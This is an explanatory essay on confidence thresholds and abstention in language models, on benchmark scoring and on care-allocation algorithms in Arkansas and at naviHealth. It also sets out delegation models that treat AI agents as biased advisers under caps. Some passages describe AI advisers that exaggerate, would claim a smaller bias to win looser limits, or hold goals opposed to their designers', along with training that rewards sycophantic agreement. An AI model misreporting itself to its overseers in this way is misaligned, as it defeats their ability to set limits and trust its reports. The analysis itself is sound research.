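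Moon then told the models how likely their own answer was to be right, so that they only had to compare that number with the threshold. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the models averaged 0.037. This suggests that they failed to apply the threshold properly, although some models' own assessments of the answer also affected their decisions. Two larger models did better on this task, scoring 0.46 and 0.31. But when they had to judge their own answers unaided, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased abstention by only about 3 points.

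The small models' probabilities were also poorly calibrated. In all four model families, preference training made these models more overconfident on multiple-choice questions, by 9 points on average, and barely changed their accuracy.

Software outside the model can handle both faults. In Moon's version, the model gives its best answer and then judges whether that answer is correct. The software recalibrates this judgement and releases the answer only if the result is above a threshold. A threshold of 50% released answers to 46% of questions, and 71% of those answers were right. The "I abstain" line released answers to only 7% of questions, and 82% of those were right. With a penalty of 1, the external threshold scored about 18 points per 100 questions and the "I abstain" line scored 5.

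The advantage was clear only at a threshold of 50%, and it depended on recalibrating with similar questions. Moon also recalibrated on one set of trivia questions and tested on another, whose subjects ranged from famous to obscure. In that test, at a threshold of 75%, the method scored worse than never answering.

Training a model to follow the threshold also gave fragile results. Moon trained one model with thresholds of 50% and 90%. It then answered 31% of questions at a threshold of 50% but only 17% at 30%, where it should have answered more. At 75% it answered 1% of questions, but over 93% when Moon added the line "Keep your reply to a few words". These results don't carry over directly to the leading models, which did respond to the threshold in the tests by Kalai and colleagues.

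### Whether training for agreement harms calibration

Training that rewards flattery could harm calibration, since a model that learns to endorse false beliefs might also become too sure of them. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. One copy gained a point for agreeing with a planted wrong answer and lost a point for contradicting it, with a bonus for confident language. Another copy was trained on ordinary questions with correct answers. Sahoo then compared both copies with the original model on 1,000 multiple-choice questions.

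The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 9.7 percentage points for the original model, 9.9 for the ordinary copy and 10.3 for the copy trained to agree. The 0.6-point difference between the original and the copy trained to agree could easily be chance (p = 0.38), so the experiment didn't find the collapse described in the paper's title. Sahoo suggests that the training was too weak. Before training, the model had corrected the planted error in two of three sampled cases.

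Recalibration afterwards cut the gap by 40% to 64%. It left the copy trained to agree with a gap of 4.2 points, slightly worse than the ordinary copy's 3.7 but better than the original's 6.0. The difference between the two copies is small compared with the uncertainty in these measurements, though Sahoo interprets it as lasting damage. Moon found overconfidence after preference training, which is stronger evidence that training for approval can affect calibration, but didn't isolate the effect of rewarding agreement.

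### A leaderboard with a penalty of one

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs a test that penalises wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes its 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. A wrong answer therefore loses as much as a right one gains, and answering raises a model's expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. When the test launched in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that never answered would have come fourth. The best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8.

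Scores have risen quickly since then. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported a score of 13 for that model soon after the launch. By the start of November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Gemini 4 Carbon at 54, Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. The new version dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the real improvement is larger than the difference between these scores.

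The test also reports a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't get right. A low rate isn't necessarily a sign of quality, because a model can get one by hardly ever answering. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model.

Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy in November, at 68%. Its score of 46 means it answered 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 11%, which together with its score implies that it answered about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong. The table shows these results under other penalties.

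| Penalty for a wrong answer | Threshold | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 68 | 59 |
| 1 | 50% | 46 | 54 |
| 3 | 75% | 2 | 44 |
| 9 | 90% | −130 | 14 |

Fable is the better model for anyone who would deduct less than about half a point for a wrong answer, and Carbon is better for everyone else. Fable might do better at higher penalties if the test's instructions specified them. The instructions tell models to answer only if they are confident, and that abstaining is better than being wrong, but they don't give the penalty.

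Artificial Analysis also uses the test in its overall ranking of models. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy counts for 10% of that ranking and a low hallucination rate for 5%. With this weighting, how likely an answer must be to be right before it improves a model's total depends on the model's other results. The threshold is about 58% with Carbon's results, and about 43% for a model with 20% accuracy and a 30% hallucination rate. With Fable's results, even replacing a blank with an answer certain to be right would barely change the total. Accuracy would rise, but so would the hallucination rate, because the same number of wrong answers would make up a larger share of the questions not answered correctly.

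### One penalty for many users

Kalai and colleagues themselves object to applying the 50% threshold everywhere. Inventing an acronym's meaning does less harm than inventing a lift's capacity limit, and overstating that limit is worse than making a small mistake while helping a student study. They had written in 2025 that the ideal penalty depends on the problem, the application and the users, so building it into a general test is impractical.

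Suppose a student looking for ideas wants any answer that is more than 50% likely to be right, while a pharmacist checking a dose wants at least 95%. If a right answer earns 1 point, their penalties for a wrong one are 1 and 19 points. An answer that is 70% likely to be right is then worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points to the student and 0.7 − 0.3 × 19 = −5 points to the pharmacist. Their disagreement interval runs from 50% to 95%, and any threshold the developer picks inside it will give at least one of them too many answers or too few. The patient who takes the dose has even more at stake than the pharmacist but does not see the question.

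An open rubric would solve this if every user stated a threshold and the model followed it. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state one, and Moon's small models did not follow one when given it. In practice, the developer sets a default, as OpenAI does for warmth.

A model could also give its best answer along with the probability that it is right, and let each reader decide whether to rely on it. Kalai and colleagues point out that this can sound unnatural, as when a model states that it is 1/365 certain of a birthday. Giving a probability also moves the decision to the reader without correcting the probability itself. If Model A gives 90% for an answer that is 70% likely to be right, a reader who wants at least 80% will rely on it, repeating the model's earlier mistake.

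## Algorithms that set hours and days of care

A confidence threshold determines whether someone gets an answer, while other algorithms set an amount, such as the hours of help a person gets at home each week or the days an insurer will pay for in a nursing home. In Arkansas and at the insurer UnitedHealth, the designers and the people who needed care agreed that some care should be provided, but their disputes over how much went to court.

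### Weekly hours in Arkansas

The Arkansas programme ARChoices pays for carers who help elderly and disabled people with tasks such as dressing and bathing, so they can stay out of nursing homes. It is part of Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. Nurses used to set each person's hours at their discretion, commonly allowing up to 56 a week, according to a case summary by the legal research site Midpage. In January 2016, the state's Department of Human Services gave the decision to an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs).

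An assessor still asked how much help a person needed with tasks such as eating or using the toilet. The algorithm then used the answers to place the person in a tier with a fixed number of hours of care, which a nurse could not adjust. Chief Judge Smith (2022) recounts in the federal appeals court ruling *Elder v. Gillespie* that almost half of the recipients lost hours.

Colin Lecher's article for The Verge, *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (2018), describes Tammy Dobbs, whose care was cut from 56 hours a week to 32, or about four and a half hours a day, although her condition hadn't improved. Recipients who sued in state court alleged an average cut of 43%, about the same as hers, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*.

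The state replied that nurses' decisions had been open to favouritism and that many people had gained hours. Lecher reports that recipients saw no evidence of favouritism and said the state couldn't produce figures for the gains or the losses. Without those figures, it is hard to tell how much the algorithm cut total hours and how much it moved hours from some people to others.

An assessment can show that one person needs more help than another, but it doesn't settle how many hours the state should pay for. Halving the hours in every tier would leave the ranking unchanged, just as dividing every predicted cancer risk by ten would. The budget limits how many hours the state can provide. Brant Fries, a University of Michigan professor who designs such systems, told Lecher that one could argue everybody should get much more care, but that an algorithm lets officials do what they can with the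 resources they have.

The cut-offs between tiers also cause errors. Suppose one tier covers people who need 20 to 40 hours and gives them 30, and the next covers people who need 40 to 60 and gives them 50. Someone who needs 39 hours gets 9 too few, and someone who needs 41 gets 9 too many. A small mistake in the assessment can have a large effect. If the algorithm overlooks a condition that adds two hours to a person's needs, that person could drop to the lower tier and lose 20 hours.

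During the litigation, lawyers for the recipients discovered that the company setting up the algorithm had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which lowered the hours of hundreds of people, according to The Markup's *Can a Robot Decide My Medical Treatment?* (2020). Unlike the choice of hours for each tier, this was an accident, and it could have been corrected without anyone changing their view of how much care people deserve.

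### What the Arkansas courts decided

Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, and Ethel Jacobs, who had Alzheimer's disease, sued in federal court in 2016 after the state reduced their care. In July, the judge ordered the state not to cut Jacobs's benefits before a final decision but declined to stop the state from using the assessment tool (Marshall, 2016, *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie*). The judge dismissed Ledgerwood's claims because Ledgerwood's circumstances at the time did not give him standing to sue.

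After a trial that autumn, Marshall ruled that Jacobs had received inadequate notice but rejected her claim that the state lacked ascertainable standards. The court ordered the state to explain in plain terms why it was reducing benefits, with reference to its method and the person's health, but did not order a different number of hours.

Seven recipients sued separately in state court in January 2017. A judge temporarily barred the state from cutting their hours, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld the order because the cuts were causing harm that money couldn't repair. In May 2018, the judge ruled that the state had not properly told the public about the new method when it adopted the rule. The Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information* explains that the ruling barred the department from using RUGs for anyone until it had adopted the rule correctly.

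The state could not go back to having nurses set hours, because a federal official told it that the Medicaid agency would not approve professional discretion as a way to allot them, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*. The department passed an emergency rule instead, and the judge held the department in contempt, as Davis reports in *DHS found in contempt over rule changes*. The state's Supreme Court later overturned the contempt order.

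Arkansas switched to another algorithm in 2019. Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who led the case against RUGs, told The Markup that the new assessment removed about 30% of existing recipients from the programme. Three of the people affected, Ginger Elder, Jacquelyn Dearmore and Benjamin Taylor, had been getting 30 to 33 hours of care a week. The state reduced Dearmore's and Taylor's hours and ended Elder's care.

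All three appealed and asked to keep their care until a hearing, which the rules allow. The state cut it anyway, which it later conceded was a mistake, and they went without services for two to three months. In 2022, the federal appeals court let their case proceed and held that recipients have a clearly established right to adequate notice of a cut. The court did not decide whether their other allegations were true because the case was at an early stage. The state settled in 2023 for $460,000 and agreed to changes meant to prevent improper cuts, according to a news report on the website of Legal Aid of Arkansas, which represented the three.

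### Days in a nursing home

Optum, the UnitedHealth division whose nurses carried out the new Arkansas assessments, bought naviHealth in 2020. NaviHealth manages patients' care after they leave the hospital for Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the public insurance for older people. Its algorithm, nH Predict, compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with the records of 6 million earlier patients. It estimates how many days the patient will stay in a nursing home, and how much therapy and what help at home they will need.

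Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT investigated nH Predict in a 2023 series, collected in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*. In one case, the tool estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would be ready to leave in 16.6 days. Her insurer stopped paying on day 17, when she still couldn't dress or use the toilet without help. A judge later called the decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of care.

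The older system had erred in the other direction. For decades, nursing homes had kept patients as long as they could and sometimes billed Medicare for unnecessary care. Most people prefer to recover at home, where their risk of infection is also lower. Several former naviHealth employees told Ross and Herman that they found the tool helpful and objected only to how the company used it.

According to internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained, naviHealth set its case managers a target in 2022 of keeping patients' total days within 3% of the algorithm's estimates. In 2023, it tightened this to less than 1%. If the algorithm allotted ten patients 100 days in total, a case manager had to keep their combined stays under 101 days to meet the new target. Amber Lynch, a former case manager, said the company fired her for missing performance goals, including this one, and for late paperwork.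 NaviHealth replied that the target was one of several measures and was based on company-wide data, and that when case managers missed it, supervisors only looked more closely at the reasons.

### When an average becomes a limit

Suppose five patients look alike to the algorithm but turn out to need 8, 12, 16, 20 and 34 days. The average is 18, so a prediction of 18 days is exactly right for the group.

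| Days needed | If everyone gets 18 days | If nobody gets more than 18 days |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 too many | enough |
| 12 | 6 too many | enough |
| 16 | 2 too many | enough |
| 20 | 2 too few | 2 too few |
| 34 | 16 too few | 16 too few |

In the middle column, the 18 surplus days equal the 18 missing ones. In the last column, patients who recover early go home early, but the other two still get fewer days than they need. The average stay drops to 14.4 days. The insurer saves 20%, all of it from the two patients who need the most care. NaviHealth's managers reported average savings of more than 20% per patient episode in a 2022 paper, but that figure doesn't show how much of the saving came from cutting unnecessary care.

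The average is also a poor limit in itself. Under the threshold rule, whether to pay for another day depends on how likely the patient is to still need care and how bad a missing day is compared with an unneeded one. In the example, 40% of patients still need care on day 17 and 20% on day 21. The limit should be 16 days if a missing day is as bad as an unneeded one, 20 if it is twice as bad, and 34 if it is nine times as bad. No such ratio makes the average of 18 days the single best limit.

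Examining the patient is better than applying any fixed limit, because it replaces the 40% with something close to 0% or 100%. A trade group for nursing homes told a Senate inquiry about a patient whom the algorithm expected to leave after 13.2 days, although doctors had prescribed intravenous medicine for 16 days beyond that. A federal court ruled in 1987 that nursing home patients have a right to an individual assessment. The federal Medicare agency has told insurers that they cannot end care solely because of a predicted length of stay.

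NaviHealth's target applied to totals, so a case manager could in principle offset a long stay with short ones. But this works only with many patients. One case manager had 27 patients when STAT's reporters visited. If their needs varied as in the table, their average would exceed the prediction by more than 1% close to half the time by chance. Even with 500 patients, this would happen about a third of the time. A 1% target is too strict for one employee, who can reliably meet it only by sending some patients home early, though it may be a sensible check on a forecast for the whole company.

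Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, told Ross and Herman that the past stays behind the prediction partly reflect who could afford to remain. If an insurer enforced the 18-day limit and then added the resulting stays to its database, the prediction for the same five patients would fall to 14.4 days and then to 12.6. There is no evidence that this has happened to nH Predict, but naviHealth has published no study of the algorithm's accuracy.

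### UnitedHealth's reply and the lawsuit

Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth in November 2023, alleging that the companies used nH Predict to deny care. In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed most of the claims because Medicare law overrides them. The remaining claims concern UnitedHealth's written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. As in Arkansas, the court will examine how the insurer made its decisions, not how many days of care a patient should have had.

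The company denies the allegation. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) states that care coordinators can approve care but not deny it, and that only physicians issue denials, after an individual review and without relying on nH Predict. It also acknowledges that coordinators use the tool to help decide when to review whether a patient still needs care. An earlier review gives the company an earlier chance to stop paying, so the prediction could shorten a stay even if a physician makes every decision independently.

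Walter's records also seem to conflict with the company's account, because a naviHealth physician cited the 16.6-day estimate when arguing that she no longer qualified. But that was in 2019, with a different insurer and before UnitedHealth owned naviHealth.

In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and on how the company evaluated and paid the staff who recommend care. UnitedHealth can withhold the data, rules and source code, so the plaintiffs may learn how staff used the predictions but not be able to check how the tool calculates them. The court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) cites a 2024 Senate report that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. UnitedHealth introduced naviHealth's reviewers and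 nH Predict together in 2019, so the increase alone doesn't show which was responsible.

By August 2026, the court had not ruled on the central allegation, and the plaintiffs had not yet asked to represent all affected members. UnitedHealth was seeking permission to add a defence that limits lawsuits over prices that have been filed with regulators. The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) argues that the company had waited too long.

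### Whether a severe cut is a matter of degree

If the baseline is no programme, 32 hours of help a week is a gain, so Dobbs and the state disagreed in degree. But they disagreed in direction if the baseline is the care she had been getting, because the state wanted to reduce it and she wanted more. One reason to use the second baseline is that recipients had arranged their lives around the earlier hours. Fries seems to accept this, since he advises governments to keep existing recipients on their old terms or change their care gradually, and he called Arkansas's failure to do so "really stupid".

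The harm from cutting care also isn't proportional to the number of hours lost. According to Midpage, the people who sued in state court went without food, stayed in soiled clothing, missed treatments and faced a higher risk of falling. Someone who needs help using the toilet in the morning and at night can't make do with twice as much help in the morning. If a cut forces someone into a nursing home, the remaining hours are worth nothing to them.

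Elder's case is a borderline fit for the definition. Arkansas stopped her care altogether, which set it at the baseline, much like the level of help that Anthropic wanted to give rival developers. But Arkansas did not object to helping people like her and disagreed only about whether she qualified.

A severe cut in hours is serious even when it is an error of degree, and the remedy for that kind of error is more hours. Closing a programme would be the right correction if it worked against its recipients, but closing ARChoices would leave nearly everyone in it worse off.

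### What notice and appeal corrected

Appeals restored care for some people, but often too late to help. When Dolores Millam broke her leg in 2020, nH Predict estimated a stay of 15 days, and UnitedHealth stopped paying soon afterwards. She lost her first two appeals. That November, a judge ordered the insurer to pay in full, after she had spent nearly three months in the nursing home and run up a bill of almost $40,000. Patients who can't take on such a debt have to leave, and winning an appeal later doesn't restore the weeks of therapy they missed.

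Even patients who win an appeal quickly may soon be denied care again. Gary Bent, who was recovering from brain surgery, won two appeals against naviHealth in July 2022 but lost a third after the company issued another denial a few days later. He went home with a fever, returned to hospital the next day and spent three weeks there recovering from meningitis. One former case manager told Ross and Herman that her supervisor had her request new medical records as soon as a patient won, so that the company could start another review. NaviHealth said that it may deny care again because an obstacle to going home, such as the lack of a wheelchair ramp, has been removed, or because it disagrees with the appeal decision.

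To challenge an amount, people also need to know how the insurer or agency arrived at it. A lawyer who represents Medicare patients in Wisconsin said she often found the algorithm's report only after filing a complaint, though naviHealth says it routinely shares the findings. Idaho, which introduced a similar formula for home care around 2011, called it a trade secret. Officials who heard appeals there would say they lacked the authority and expertise to question its results. A recipient in Arkansas with diabetes could have argued that 32 hours weren't enough, but had no way of knowing that the software was mishandling diabetes.

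Tech Policy Press' *Automation and the Fight for Care* points out that a successful appeal changes one person's care but not the algorithm. People who get more care than they need have no reason to appeal, so appeals reveal only shortfalls. Designers could still use appeals to find where the amounts are too low. If people with one diagnosis keep winning, for example, the algorithm is probably giving that group too little. NaviHealth tracked appeals, but Lynch said her supervisor treated them as a problem with her work and told her that her patients were appealing too often. The company said it asks patients why they appeal so that it can improve its services.

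## An economic model of an adviser who wants to go further than the decision-maker

Arkansas could in principle have let its nurses keep setting hours of care, with a cap on how many they could award, instead of having an algorithm set them. Economists model this kind of choice with two people. A decision-maker is responsible for an action, and an adviser knows more about the situation but wants a higher level of action than the decision-maker.

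### Why only vague advice survives

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much such an adviser can convey by talking. In the best-known version of their model, the state of the world is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and only the adviser sees it. The decision-maker wants an action equal to the state, while the adviser wants one that is higher by b, the adviser's bias. Each loses the square of the distance between the actual action and the one they want, as in the reminder model. Both know b. The adviser's message doesn't itself affect either one's loss, and the decision-maker can't check whether it is true.

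Suppose b is 0.05 and the state is 0.40. If the decision-maker took reports at face value, the adviser would report 0.45. Knowing this, the decision-maker would subtract 0.05 from every report, so the adviser would report 0.50. The decision-maker would then subtract 0.10, and so on. Precise reports aren't credible because the adviser can always gain by making them slightly higher.

Vague messages avoid this problem because the adviser can exaggerate only by sending a message that leads to a much higher action. When b is 0.05, three messages work.

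| Message | States it covers | Decision-maker's action |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Middle | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| High | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

The decision-maker responds to each message by choosing the midpoint of that message's range. In state 0.40, the adviser wants an action of 0.45. "Middle" leads to an action of 0.30, which is 0.15 too low, and "high" leads to 0.73, which is 0.28 too high. The adviser therefore truthfully says "middle".

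At each boundary, the adviser must be indifferent between the two neighbouring messages. The action the adviser wants there, the boundary plus b, must lie halfway between the two actions that the messages lead to. This makes each range 4b longer than the one below it, or 0.2 in the example. With N messages, the extra lengths add up to

4b × (1 + 2 + … + (N − 1)) = 2bN(N − 1).

This total has to be below 1 to leave room for the lowest range. For b = 0.05, it is 0.6 with three messages and 1.2 with four, so the adviser can use at most three. Once b reaches 0.25, only one message is possible, and it conveys nothing because it covers every state.

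Three messages are also only the best case, because the decision-maker may ignore the adviser, who then has no reason to say anything informative. Crawford and Sobel proved that advice takes this form under much more general assumptions. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found incorrect statements in the proof and repaired it, and the theorem still holds.

### Letting the adviser decide under a cap

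The decision-maker can also restrict which actions are allowed and let the adviser choose among them. Bengt Holmström analysed this problem in *On The Theory of Delegation*. Anesi and Seidmann (2009) explain in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* that the best rule for the model above is to allow every action up to a cap.

With a cap of c, the adviser chooses the state plus b when that is below c, and otherwise chooses c. The cap therefore matters only in states between c − b and 1. In those states the action is always c, so the decision-maker does best if c equals their average, (c − b + 1) / 2. Solving for c gives

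c = 1 − b.

When b is 0.05, the cap is 0.95 and applies in states above 0.9. Below 0.9, the action is 0.05 too high, which gives a loss of b². States above 0.9 make up a share 2b of the total, and their average loss is only b²/3. The expected loss is therefore b²(1 − 2b) + 2b × b²/3, or b² − 4b³/3.

The table compares the decision-maker's expected loss under each arrangement. With no advice, the best action is 0.5, and the expected loss is 1/12, or 0.083.

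| Bias b | Usable messages | Loss with messages | Loss with full delegation | Best cap | Loss with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 | 0.95 | 0.0023 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.8 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.7 | 0.054 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.5 | 0.083 |

At a bias of 0.05, delegating without a cap achieves nearly all of the improvement, and adding the cap reduces the remaining loss by only 7%. The cap matters more as the bias grows. At 0.3, full delegation is worse than no advice, but delegation under a cap is considerably better than either. At 0.5, the best cap is the action the decision-maker would have chosen alone, so the adviser adds nothing.

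In *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002), Dessein compared full delegation with communication and found that a decision-maker should prefer to delegate unless the conflict is large relative to the uncertainty about the state. In the table, full delegation beats messages whenever more than one message is usable. The adviser gains from delegation too. At a bias of 0.05, the adviser's expected loss is 0.018 with messages and 0.0003 under the cap. But Melumad and Shibano show in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers* (1991) that when the parties disagree enough, introducing communication can benefit the decision-maker and harm the adviser.

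Delegation works only if the decision-maker leaves the adviser's choice alone. An adviser who chooses 0.65 reveals that the state is 0.60, and the decision-maker would then like to change the action to 0.60. An adviser who expected this would choose a higher number, so delegation would no longer prevent exaggeration. Dessein found that even keeping a right to veto the adviser's choice typically hurts the decision-maker, unless the conflict is extreme.

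A cap works by limiting which actions are permitted. According to Anesi and Seidmann, Melumad and Shibano proved that no other way of turning the adviser's reports into actions improves on the best set of permitted actions. Later work extended this result to rules that pick the action partly at random.

### An adviser who wants the reverse

Now suppose the adviser's preferred action falls as the state rises, from 1 in state 0 to 0 in state 1. Without advice, the decision-maker would choose 0.5. In state 0.8, the decision-maker wants to move up to 0.8, while the adviser wants to move down to 0.2. The two want to move in opposite directions from 0.5 in every state except state 0.5.

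The upward-biased adviser, by contrast, mostly agrees with the decision-maker about direction. With a bias of 0.05, the two disagree about it only in states between 0.45 and 0.5, where the decision-maker wants slightly less than 0.5 and the adviser slightly more.

The table gives the decision-maker's expected loss with each adviser under different limits.

| Permitted actions | Adviser who wants the state plus 0.05 | Adviser who wants 1 minus the state |
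|---|---|---|
| Any | 0.0025 | 0.333 |
| Up to 0.95 | 0.0023 | 0.331 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.043 | 0.141 |
| Only 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

No other set of permitted actions would make the reversed adviser useful. If this adviser picks the higher of two actions in one state, the adviser will also pick it over the other in every lower state. The chosen action can therefore stay the same or fall as the state rises, but it can't rise. The decision-maker's expected loss is

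1/12 + the average of (action − 0.5)² − 2 × the covariance of action and state.

The covariance is positive only if higher states tend to lead to higher actions, which this adviser never allows. So neither of the last two terms can reduce the loss, and the decision-maker does best by fixing the action at 0.5.

Choosing the action at random doesn't help either. In *Prior-Free Delegation*, McGovern, Napp and Zheng (2026) state the general rule that an adviser whose preferred action rises with the state will report honestly only if the average action never falls as the reported state rises. Reversing the scale of actions shows that, for a reversed adviser, the average action can never rise with the reported state. Any randomness only adds to the decision-maker's loss.

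If a decision-maker knows that the adviser is reversed and does the opposite of what the adviser recommends, the adviser can undo this correction by anticipating it. In state 0.8, for example, the adviser wants 0.2 and would recommend 0.8 to get it. OpenAI could correct the GPT-2 bug by restoring the sign of the reward because, unlike the adviser, the reward didn't change in response to the correction.

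Whether the adviser's preferred action rises or falls with the state also matters more here than the size of the disagreement. Suppose a mildly reversed adviser's preferred action falls from 0.6 to 0.4 as the state rises from 0 to 1. Letting this adviser decide gives a loss of 0.12, compared with 0.16 for an adviser with an upward bias of 0.4. But capping the biased adviser's action at 0.6 reduces the loss to 0.075, which is better than no advice, while no limit on the reversed adviser's choices beats no advice. Limiting discretion can therefore make an adviser who disagrees only in degree useful, at least while the bias is below 0.5, but it can't do so for this reversed adviser.

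*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies a designer who doesn't know whether a medical AI shares the designer's goals or has exactly opposite ones. The designer decides which facts about patients the AI may see and then treats patients according to its report. Suppose a quarter of patients need a treatment, and the benefit of treating someone who needs it equals the harm of treating someone who doesn't. If the AI sees only a fact that singles out 1% of patients, it can cause at most that 1% to receive the wrong treatment. If the fact singled out a larger share, the best possible result would improve and the worst would decline by equal amounts. A designer who is worried enough about the worst case gives the AI no information. Limiting the AI's influence reduces the harm it can do if its goals are opposed to the designer's, but the AI is worth consulting only because it might share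 those goals.

### Caps and advice for AI agents

In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) apply the same model to AI agents, where a cap could limit spending, tools or permissions. They don't need to assume that an AI has desires like a person's, because if its choices are coherent, they can be described as if it were maximising something. When the bias is known, Bergemann, Koh and Morris also find that the best cap is 1 − b.

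They then suppose that the user doesn't know the bias. As long as no possible bias is above the resulting cap, a single cap is still best, at

1 − √(average bias² + variance of the bias).

For example, if the bias is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.25, the average is 0.15 and the cap is 0.82. That is tighter than the 0.85 suitable for a known bias of 0.15, because large biases do disproportionate harm. The expected loss is 0.0233, compared with 0.0220 if the user could learn the bias and set the cap to match. The user can't get that improvement by asking the agent about its bias, because a more biased agent would claim to be less biased to get a looser cap.

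Uncertainty about the bias can even reduce the expected loss when the average bias is large. With a known bias of 0.4, the expected loss is 0.075. If the bias is instead equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.5, the loss falls slightly to 0.073, because the cap limits the harm from the more biased agent while the less biased one still uses its discretion well.

In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) had eight language models play the adviser, with biases from 0 to 0.12. The models usually stated the true number plus their bias, rather than sending the vague messages the theory predicts. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of that sum. The models behaved almost the same whether they were told to be honest or to maximise their own payoff. In laboratory experiments, people also tend to reveal more than the theory predicts.

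Some of the models could produce the theoretical ranges when told how many there should be. Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct range in 84% to 99% of its messages, while the four models that don't reason before answering almost never did. But vagueness wouldn't have helped the adviser in this experiment, because the decision-maker was a statistical program that learned from the messages to subtract the bias. With a bias of 0.05, a precise adviser would lose 0.0025, while one who used the three vague messages would lose 0.018. Hasani Balyani and colleagues note that their results don't show what the models would do if vagueness helped the adviser.

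The line between advising and deciding can also be unclear. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), which discusses AI in organisations, points out that a system can gain real authority by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs, even if managers still sign off on the decision. A company may then have delegated without setting a cap.

### Yes-or-no decisions

When the choice is whether to act, the disagreement interval takes the place of the bias. Xu models an agency that sees an algorithm's risk score and can either decide itself or delegate the decision to a social worker who has further information. Delegating is strictly better for the agency only if that information could move the risk to either side of the whole disagreement interval. The agency and the social worker would then agree on the decision, whatever the social worker learned.

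Suppose the score is 5%, and the agency considers a miss as bad as 99 false alarms, so it wants to act whenever the score is above 1%. If it acts immediately, its expected loss is 0.95 false alarms. The table shows what happens if it delegates instead.

| Social worker acts above | Risk after the social worker's information | Agency's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% or 40% | 0.51 |
| 10% | 3% or 20% | 2.71 |
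| 50% | 0.5% or 40% | 4.95 |

In the first row, the agency would agree with either decision, so it gains from the social worker's knowledge. In the second, the social worker takes no action at 3%, where the agency would have acted. The third row has the same information as the first but a wider disagreement interval, and the social worker never acts. Xu proves in general that replacing a disagreement interval with a wider one that contains it never makes delegation more valuable and sometimes makes it less valuable.

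Better information doesn't always make the social worker a better delegate either. Suppose the score is 15% and the social worker acts above 10%. If further information could move the risk only to 12% or 18%, the social worker acts in both cases, as the agency wants, and the agency's expected loss is 0.85. If better information could move the risk to 5% or 25%, the social worker does not act at 5%, and the agency's expected loss rises to 2.85. An agency that is free to choose can avoid this by making the decision itself.

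Xu concludes that requiring a human to make every final decision can lead to worse decisions than the algorithm would make alone. Xu treats the European Union's AI Act as such a rule because it requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, though people can oversee a system without making each decision. Requiring the most accurate possible score can also backfire. If the agency has to rely on the social worker, a less informative score may keep the social worker's decisions closer to what the agency wants.

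### What the models assume

Crawford and Sobel's model and Xu's both assume that everyone knows how the two parties' preferences differ. A cap still works well if the decision-maker is somewhat wrong about this difference. If they think the bias is 0.05 when it is 0.1, they will set the cap at 0.95 instead of 0.9, which raises the expected loss only from 0.0087 to 0.0089. A mistake about whether to delegate at all can increase the loss much more. Full delegation has a lower expected loss than no advice up to a bias of about 0.29. A decision-maker who believes the bias is half its true size would keep delegating until the true bias reached 0.58, where the loss is four times that of having no adviser. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reaches a similar result in a model of people who think an AI's preferences are closer to their own than they are.

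The cap also depends on the bias being the same in every state. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) shows that allowing a single range of actions is best when preferences are sufficiently aligned, but in other cases the best rule leaves gaps between the permitted actions. For example, a cautious adviser might want to move in the right direction from 0.5 but only a fifth as far as the decision-maker. Giving this adviser full discretion leaves the decision-maker with a loss of 0.053. Allowing only the actions 0.25 and 0.75 reduces the loss to 0.021, because the adviser can no longer stay near the middle.

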